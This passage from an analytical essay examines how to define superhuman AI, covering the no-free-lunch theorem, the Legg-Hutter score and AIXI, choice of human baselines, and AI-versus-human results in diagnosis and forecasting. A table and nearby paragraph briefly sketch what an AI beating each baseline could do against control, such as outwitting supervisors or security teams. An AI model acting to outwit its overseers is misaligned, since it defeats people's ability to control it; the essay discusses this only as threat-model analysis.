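Leaving out some patterns doesn't always give one method a better average than another. If the possible patterns are 001, 010 and 100, every order again takes two looks on average. Igel and Toussaint (2004) show in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that when all the patterns in a set count equally, all methods have the same average if and only if shuffling the values of any pattern in the set always produces another pattern in the set. Such sets are rare even in the tiny example, where they make up only 15 of the 255 possible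 sets.

Real problems seem to have a lot of structure. One sign of structure is that a short program can reproduce a large amount of data. This is almost never possible with random data. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of zeros and ones have a description at least 20 digits shorter than the string, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Yet *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real data sets are highly compressible, and that neural networks favour simple patterns. Even networks designed for images have useful biases on tables of data that look nothing like images.

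Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, but they caution that structure helps only if the search method fits it. If the values rise from A to C but you assume that they fall, you will start at the wrong end. A defender of general intelligence therefore has to explain why a method would suit our world. The obvious explanation is evolution and upbringing for humans, and training on data from the same world for an AI.

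The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was harsher about Chollet's use of the theorem, which he called trivial. The theorem is at least a useful reminder that no method can learn without assumptions. But it doesn't rule out that an AI with better assumptions, more knowledge and faster computers could outperform humans at everything humans do.

### The Legg-Hutter score

If counting all problems equally is the mistake, one remedy is to give simpler problems more weight, as suggested by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes this as a replacement for the uniform average. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption absurd for any real situation and argues that a preference for simplicity makes general learning possible without specifying what kind of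 structure the world has.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also coauthored DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, used this idea to define intelligence mathematically. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Any abilities that produce success count, including ones that humans lack, because the definition doesn't list the mental abilities an agent needs.

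The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup> *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π).

- **ν** is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Chess against a particular opponent, with a reward for winning, is one example. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- ***V*<sub>ν</sub>(π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
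- ***K*(ν)** is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>** is the environment's weight. Each extra digit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more digits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it has to learn, and an agent that learns slowly misses rewards.

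AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities after each observation and always chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Genewein and colleagues call this limit "universal AI" and place it at the far end of a continuum that runs through AGI and ASI.

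AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they already know a lot about the planet, and that you would not want AIXI to drive your car. Genewein and colleagues think the fair comparison is with an AIXI that has seen the same training data as its rival. Even then, a specialised system might beat it on a particular set of tests, though AIXI would eventually win as the set broadened.

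Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, however fast computers become. The score depends on the value of *K* for infinitely many environments. To know *K* for an environment, you need to be sure that no shorter program describes it. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time before producing anything, and there is no general procedure for determining whether a program will ever finish.

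Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even make a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's next action. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and it can take forever to confirm a tie. If an agent only has to choose an action very close to the best, a program can eventually settle on its choice, but there is no way to know when the program has run for long enough.

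The theory can still be useful despite these results, just as engineers can learn from an ideal engine that nobody can build. But *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the score is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally either, but to think about what happens as the set of tasks keeps growing.

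### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language or, in the mathematical theory, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the language can change which agent scores higher. The programs in this invented example are unrealistically short to keep the numbers simple.

| Environment | Reward for agent P | Reward for agent Q | Program length in language 1 | Program length in language 2 |
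|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeating pattern | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| Playing noughts and crosses | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| Running a warehouse | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | 7 |

In language 1, P scores 0.119 and Q scores 0.104. In language 2, P scores 0.065 and Q scores 0.242. Neither agent has changed.

For pure prediction, the choice of language matters much less. A program in one language can begin with a translator for another, so a change of language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee exists for agents that act.

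They constructed a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one unpleasant environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent does anything else. An AIXI agent that uses this machine will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. It will never discover its mistake, because that would mean risking all its future rewards. A system that only predicts sees what happens regardless of what it predicted, so it can correct its errors.

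Leike and Hutter chose a bad enough policy to obtain an AIXI that scores close to the minimum on a different reference machine. They also showed that any policy a computer can follow, including "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

A defender could object that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the machine can imitate a standard machine with a short extra program, but this excludes little. If the "tiny reward" is 0.001, the machine that keeps AIXI obedient can imitate the standard one with 10 extra digits. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

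Dominance doesn't require weighting the tasks, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. So even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing. A useful comparison has to either weight the tasks or leave some out.

### Tasks of human interest

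Simplicity is also a strange guide to importance. If the shortest description of a board game takes 1,000 bits and that of a hospital takes a million, the game gets more than 10^300,000 times as much weight as the hospital. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with Legg and Hutter's focus on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for AI that has to be useful in our world.

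They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". They warn that a hard restriction, which removes all other tasks, "would invalidate many" of universal AI's optimality guarantees. AIXI has the highest weighted average over all computable tasks, but a more specialised agent may do better on the tasks that remain. Similarly, in the example above, P scores higher than Q in language 1 on the three environments together, but without the repeating pattern, Q scores 0.029 and P scores 0.006.

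A soft restriction would keep every task but give more weight to those that people are likely to care about. Genewein and colleagues mention changing the reference machine as one way to do this, since a machine on which interesting tasks have short programs gives them high weights. The freedom to choose the machine, which Leike and Hutter found so damaging, then becomes useful, but one can no longer claim that the weights come from mathematics alone.

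Losing AIXI's guarantees matters little to a task-based definition of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition compares a machine with humans, not with the best possible agent. But a hard restriction does remove the theoretical endpoint that Genewein and colleagues use for their continuum.

Restricting the tasks means someone has to choose them. A hospital, an army and a mathematics department would draw up different lists. Lists of paid work leave out tasks nobody pays for, and an AI company that writes its own list can favour tasks its model does well. Tasks of "future human interest" are even harder to list, because nobody knows what people will care about in 2100, and AI may influence it.

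Whether an AI outperforms humans on a stated list of tasks is an objective question, even though the choice of list is not. A committee chose the ten events of the decathlon and could have chosen others, but the winner still depends on how the athletes perform. The choice of list matters less as the AI's advantage becomes broader. If the AI far outperforms humans on the lists that a hospital, an army and a mathematics department would each draw up, there is little room to dispute that it is superintelligent. If it wins on only one of the three, anyone who calls it superintelligent should say which list they are using.

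### LeCun and Hassabis

There was a public argument in December 2025 about what "general" means. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, at which he said humans are terrible compared with machines because we can't remember enough possible sequences of moves.

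Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it impressive that humans had invented chess, science and jumbo jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

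LeCun, Goldfeder and two colleagues responded in their 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, from Hassabis's general intelligence, the ability to adapt to any computable task. They deny that humans have either. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

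Hassabis is right that falling short of universal intelligence doesn't make humans narrow. But his own standard is too easy to meet, since even a cheap laptop is approximately a Turing machine. LeCun is right that human abilities are limited, but his chess example actually supports the possibility of superintelligence. If humans are bad even at a game they have studied for centuries, machines may have a lot of room to outperform them at other things too. (LeCun's own reason for doubting that such machines would be dangerous is different. He says that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.)

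### Measuring the speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg-Hutter definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could be good at everything computable. They note that a fixed amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But as they acknowledge, progress on one task can help with others that share its structure. An agent also doesn't have to be good at everything for the definition to apply to it, because the definition can still assign it a low score.

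Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which emphasises how quickly a system learns. Their complaint that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability seems unfair. *Universal Intelligence* describes intelligence as the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible, and its score penalises slow learners.

Measuring how fast a system learns doesn't reward it for having memorised the answers. But the measure needs more detail before it can rank two systems. One might reach 80% accuracy after ten examples and never improve, while another needs a thousand examples but reaches 99%. Previous experience matters too, since a pianist will learn the organ faster than someone who has never touched a keyboard. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, tries to allow for this by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills over a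 "scope of tasks", taking into account what it already knew.

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun has since emphasized that real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without any prior training. Even then, the system must rely on assumptions that evolution or its designers have built in.

Measuring speed doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem either. The number of looks in the three-point example measured speed, and it was the same for every method. Some systems can learn faster than others on average only if some tasks count more than others or don't count at all. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks by requiring "utility", but they admit that they haven't defined it precisely and say that the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument. But the definition can determine whether a system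 counts as a fast learner. A system that picks up new languages in an hour but takes months to learn any new physical skill would be a very fast learner on a translator's list of useful tasks and a very slow one on a surgeon's.

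## Which humans a superhuman system must beat

"Better than humans" could mean better than a randomly chosen adult, a Nobel laureate, or a thousand engineers with computers. Published definitions use very different baselines. Genewein and colleagues use the median human for AGI but large groups of experts for ASI. Chojecki describes another definition of AGI that compares an AI with well-educated adults.

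### Five baselines

The table lists five possible baselines and what an AI could do if it beat each one, assuming it wins at all the tasks relevant to each column.

| Baseline | Replacing labour | Scientific progress | Keeping control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Do jobs that most adults can learn quickly | Very little | Fool many members of the public |
| Best individual | Do any job that one person does alone | Make discoveries that need one brilliant researcher | Outwit any one supervisor |
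| Expert team | Do the work of a whole department | Solve problems that need many specialists | Outplan a security team that has no computers |
| Expert team with ordinary software | Do the work of a well-equipped department | Outpace a laboratory that doesn't use AI | Outwit an organisation that doesn't use AI |
| Expert team with the same AI | Do the work at least as well without human help | Do research at least as fast without human help | Outwit defenders who use a copy of it |

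"Best individual" could mean the best person at each task or the one person who is best across all tasks. No leading chemist is also a leading lawyer and a leading surgeon. An AI that equalled a good specialist in every field would therefore have a far wider range than any human, although it wouldn't outdo the specialists in their own fields. Genewein and colleagues think such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI.

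An AI can replace workers without beating the hardest baseline, a person working with the AI. Suppose the AI does work worth $100 an hour alone and $110 an hour with a person's help. If the person costs $30 an hour, the employer is $20 an hour better off using the AI alone.

The last baseline also depends on which AI the team has. If the team has an older model, a win may show only that the new model is better than the old one. For questions about control, though, a team with an older model may be the right comparison, since people trying to contain an AI may not be able to trust a copy of it.

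A baseline can also move while the AI stays the same. On Chojecki's scale, the score for each ability runs from 0 for a low reference point to 1 for a high one, such as the performance of an expert team. If these points are 40 and 90 on some test, an AI that gets 90 has a score of 1. If the experts then get better software and reach 120, the same AI has a score of (90 − 40) ÷ (120 − 40), or about 0.63. The scale also stops at 1, so an AI that got 500 on the test would have the same score as one that tied with the experts.

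### Human ability and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that biology fixes human ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI. Advances in AI will therefore often make people more capable too, which can raise the human performance that AI is compared with.

They don't think tools can make up for every human weakness. In slides about their original essay, which are on the World Bank's website, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human abilities. Chess has a computational limit, writing an intrinsic one, and medical research a limit of knowledge. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where a machine that calculates faster has an advantage. In medical research, for example, a machine can't calculate the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

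Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, objects that there is no "human level" at forecasting or anything else. The best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Better methods and equipment then raise the record further. In Alexander's baseball example, Mark McGwire with steroids outperformed Ty Cobb without them. He argues that treating the current record as the highest possible is like seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light.

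If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4. Going from a million people to 8 billion multiplies the population by 8,000 but adds only 1.5 standard deviations. Real abilities may have more extreme outliers, as Alexander believes. If they don't, new tools will probably raise the record more than more people will.

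Narayanan and Kapoor reply that changes in human performance are central to their thesis and do not refute it. They ask whether Alexander thinks they would expect someone from the prehistoric savanna to predict modern elections. They also deny that forecasting has a fixed maximum accuracy, since better polling leads to better forecasts. They claim that trained teams with fairly simple software can get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow.

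This answers the charge that they had overlooked human progress, but it doesn't show that humans will keep up, because the same tool can raise human performance a little and AI performance a lot. Alexander's history of broken records is a good reason to doubt that today's records are limits, but some tasks do have a limit, and people may be close to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also need to keep one meaning of "human" throughout. Their forecasting prediction is about human teams with "simple automated tools", so an AI could clearly refute it. Their broader claim, that AI is not more intelligent than people acting with its help, uses a much more demanding baseline. If an AI beat the forecasting teams, replying that people could now use that AI would defend the broader claim but give up the prediction.

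### The regress

If people may use any tool they can invent, no AI can ever beat them, because they could build a superintelligence and give it the task. By the same reasoning, a forklift can't lift more than a human, since humans can drive forklifts. A baseline with unlimited tools therefore makes the term "superhuman" useless. Genewein and colleagues say that such a baseline clearly goes against the spirit of their terms.

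They solve this by restricting both the tools and the time. They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of expert-level people who coordinate well and work for 10 years on a single problem with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. An ASI has to outperform such groups reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group has 30,000 experts, the ASI has to do better in about a year than they do in 300,000 person-years of work.

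Genewein and colleagues judge that the experts could not first build an ASI and then hand it the problem. They might still build useful narrow systems. DeepMind, for example, started in 2010 and had a very accurate version of AlphaFold by 2020. The group's size doesn't lower the baseline, which is the best result the experts could achieve in any way, including by letting the most brilliant one work alone.

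Nobody can run this comparison, because today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010 and no one will pay 30,000 of them to work on a single problem for a decade. The nearest evidence comes from problems that a whole research field failed to solve for many years, but researchers in even a large field divide their attention among thousands of problems.

The fixed date also gives AI an advantage at newer tasks. In 2010, nobody knew how to train a large language model, so an AI could beat the hypothetical experts at this partly because its training data include what people have discovered since. Moving the date forward could avoid this, but each move would give the experts better AI and bring back some of the regress.

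This baseline suits questions about scientific progress, because an AI that beat it could do in a year what would take a whole field a decade. It is less suited to questions about control, because people who had to stop a dangerous AI would have current technology, probably including other AI systems, and might have days rather than 10 years.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They say this test could be much harder to pass, since people might be able to improve on an AI's work until it was far into the superintelligent range.

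They decline to use this test because it invites the misunderstanding that people would be obsolete. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that humans find worthwhile. This is mainly an objection to the name. The test measures something important, and researchers can try it on individual tasks, which they can't do with a test against imaginary 2010 experts. But passing it on one task proves little, since a pocket calculator passes it for multiplication, where help from mathematicians wouldn't improve the results.

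### Does human help improve the result?

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as teams. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match where each could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Giving both players a computer seems to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage, though a few games are weak evidence.

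In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later wrote that a strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat even Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. He credited the amateurs' success to how they worked with their machines. For years, people cited the tournament as evidence that a human with a computer would always be better than a computer alone.

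Chess programs then improved so much that human help became nearly worthless. In correspondence chess, players may use programs and can spend days on a move, yet almost all games at the top level now end in draws. This leaves little room for human judgement to make a difference, though it doesn't prove that people add nothing, since even a better player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes.

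A simple model shows why help can turn into a hindrance. Suppose a person corrects half of an AI's wrong answers but also spoils a tenth of its right ones. If the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time, the team is right

0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)

of the time. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the team reaches 74%. With one that is right 95% of the time, the team falls to 88%. The person is equally good at checking in both cases, but once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, there are too few mistakes to correct and too many right answers to spoil.

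This also shows that the regress tacitly assumes people know when to leave an AI's answer unchanged. If they don't, people with an AI may do worse than the AI alone.

Experiments have found the same problem outside chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while those that involved creating something showed more promise. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the averages are weak evidence about current AI, but the model above suggests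 that better AI would make the losses more common unless people also learned when to defer to it.

A later medical study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model* (2025), compared several baselines on the same kind of case. It tested AMIE, a Google language model for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians from a group of 20 read each case and first listed possible diagnoses without help. One, chosen at random, could then use search engines and standard medical resources, while the other could use these and AMIE. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten listed.

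| Who made the list | Right diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search and standard resources | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with these resources and AMIE | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% |

Clinicians scored about seven percentage points higher with AMIE than with search, but still about seven points lower than AMIE alone. They could have matched AMIE by copying its list of diagnoses, but they could not have known that this was the best policy. On this narrow task, AI alone had already beaten a person with AI. It had not beaten a hospital, and it worked from written case reports without examining any patients.

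### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that compared an AI system with doctors on simulated cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and revises its theories as the results come in. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

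An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), had made the gap look much larger. The AI got 80% of the hard cases right in one configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one, while physicians averaged 19.9% and the best physician got 41%. The physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the original cases and their answers were on the internet.

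The AI's advantage therefore fell from roughly four times the physicians' accuracy to 2.3 times, mostly because the physicians' score rose. Access to reference materials probably helped, although the two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways. The 2025 physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's main score covered all 304. That difference doesn't explain the AI's lead, since AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set.

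The 2025 physicians also had no specialists among them. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists, who would normally refer a patient with a possible rare cancer to an oncologist. Each physician worked alone and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The AI had one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who kept track of the most likely diagnoses and another who looked for evidence against them.

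Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether to compare the AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The answer depends on what someone has to decide. For a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist within a day's travel, the lone generalist is a realistic baseline, and a score of 83% against 36% is a strong argument for getting the AI. A large hospital can't use this comparison to decide whether it still needs its specialists. It also matters that the doctors in the comparison had no AI tools. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, so a doctor without AI may no longer be typical even in a small clinic.

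The journal's hard cases also can't show that an AI diagnoses more accurately than a good hospital. An answer counts as correct if it matches the published diagnosis, which doctors and pathologists had worked out with far more time and resources than the 21 physicians had. Even a perfect AI could only tie with those doctors and pathologists on accuracy, though it might reach the same answer sooner or with cheaper tests.

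## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the limits of human performance

On some tasks, the best possible result may be only slightly better than what skilled people already achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting and persuasion are two such tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They mean teams of humans in particular, and especially teams with "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest.

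An AI that ties with trained humans would not refute this, and neither would one that beats untrained people.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that both tasks have high irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove because the outcome is partly random given the available data. They think trained humans are already close to this limit.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability someone gives an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses.

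If the candidate's chance really is 70%, this forecaster can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no other answer does better. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster gives it probability *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Skill can reduce only the second term. Someone who says 60% when the true probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.22, and perfect judgement would improve it by only 0.01.

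However, the limit depends on what a forecaster knows. Suppose local polls, in a language nobody on a team can read, reveal whether the candidate's chance is 90% or 50%, and the two are equally likely. Someone who reads the polls can expect a score of 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 on average. The limit of 0.21 applied only to people who hadn't read them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which an AI forecaster from the company Preseen worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

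Alexander sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Still, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others without finding a decisive refutation. He considers it a good test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, there may be something special about that level. If it goes far beyond them, he thinks we should expect the same in other skills.

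In at least one subject, good forecasters don't seem to be near the limit. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, and it then did. Random errors should fall on both sides, so forecasters who always miss in the same direction could in principle correct for it. Some experts dispute this pattern, and it may not apply to geopolitics, but the example shows that forecasters' surprise at an event doesn't prove it was unpredictable.

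### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

The usual human baseline for forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how Tetlock began collecting experts' economic and political predictions in the 1980s and waited to see which came true. The experts were barely more accurate than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who were good at forecasting, whom he called superforecasters.

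Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from prediction websites, where people bet on events or publish probabilities for them.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, which means that chance alone would often produce a gap that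 large. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters.

Harford reports that by October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always answers 50% would score 50.

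As the institute says, these results support the view that AI systems match superforecasters rather than surpass them. Even this is uncertain, because the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and answered different questions than today's AI systems did. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn of 2026.

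Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasters in 2024 also worked largely alone and did little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench does use the superforecasters' median forecast, which captures the benefit of combining opinions but not of discussing them.

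Many of the questions are also unrelated to geopolitics. Good Judgment's examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

### Copying the market

Another objection is that AI systems may get much of their accuracy from other forecasters. On market questions, ForecastBench gives participants the current market price, which is a crowd's estimate of the probability. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

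Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions to see what the AI systems added to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, so they would have scored higher by copying it. After a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better than the price. ForecastBench's own models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.93.

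This justifies Good Judgment's suspicion about most systems but not about the best one. On market questions, Cassi's system scored 5.67 points more than a forecaster who copied the price, while the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 4.67 points more. Others had singled out these two entries before Dominus did the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them separately. When tested this way, both beat the price (*p* = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The best AI seems to have added about as much to the market's estimate as the best humans did, although the human result is based on only 57 questions.

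Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only tied with the market. Superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by putting the chance of a cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. If the market's probability was 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 and theirs was zero. Such a small difference on one decision is weak evidence of skill, because a reckless forecaster would have scored just as well. Stronger evidence would require many such decisions, though Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on them.

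### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid most of these problems. Its professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer the same questions as AI bots in the same weeks, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten Pros faced ten of the best bots on 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and comment on each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half.

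For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. The third column below converts each average score into a more familiar form.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Equivalent probability from the bots when the Pros say 70% | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
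|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score. The top of this range corresponds to the bots giving a probability of about 72% when the Pros give 70%. The spring tournament is therefore evidence that AI was not far ahead of a good human team at the time.

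Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reported an even closer result, with a p-value of 0.935. The change since spring was also not statistically significant. Two seasons with a gap near zero could mean that AI has reached a limit or that it is on its way to surpassing the Pros.

Humans look better in comparisons between individuals. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, though in summer only four did. Adding more bots to a team doesn't necessarily improve its score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the team of ten bots.

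Good Judgment's July reply relied on an earlier statement from Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) that Pros had led every season by a large margin. That was true of most of the seasons Metaculus had analysed at the time, but the spring and summer results have since made it out of date.

### The Metaculus Cups

Metaculus also runs seasonal Cups that anyone can enter. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches and says they don't prove equality. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

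Rankings in the Cups can also overstate a bot's skill, because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, apparently in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

By November, Alexander thought AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The tournaments are much better evidence that AI equalled the best humans than that it beat them. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how much a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are often the questions that governments and businesses need answered.

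### Accuracy, speed and money

AI forecasters have a much clearer lead in speed and cost. Alexander asked one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, and took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

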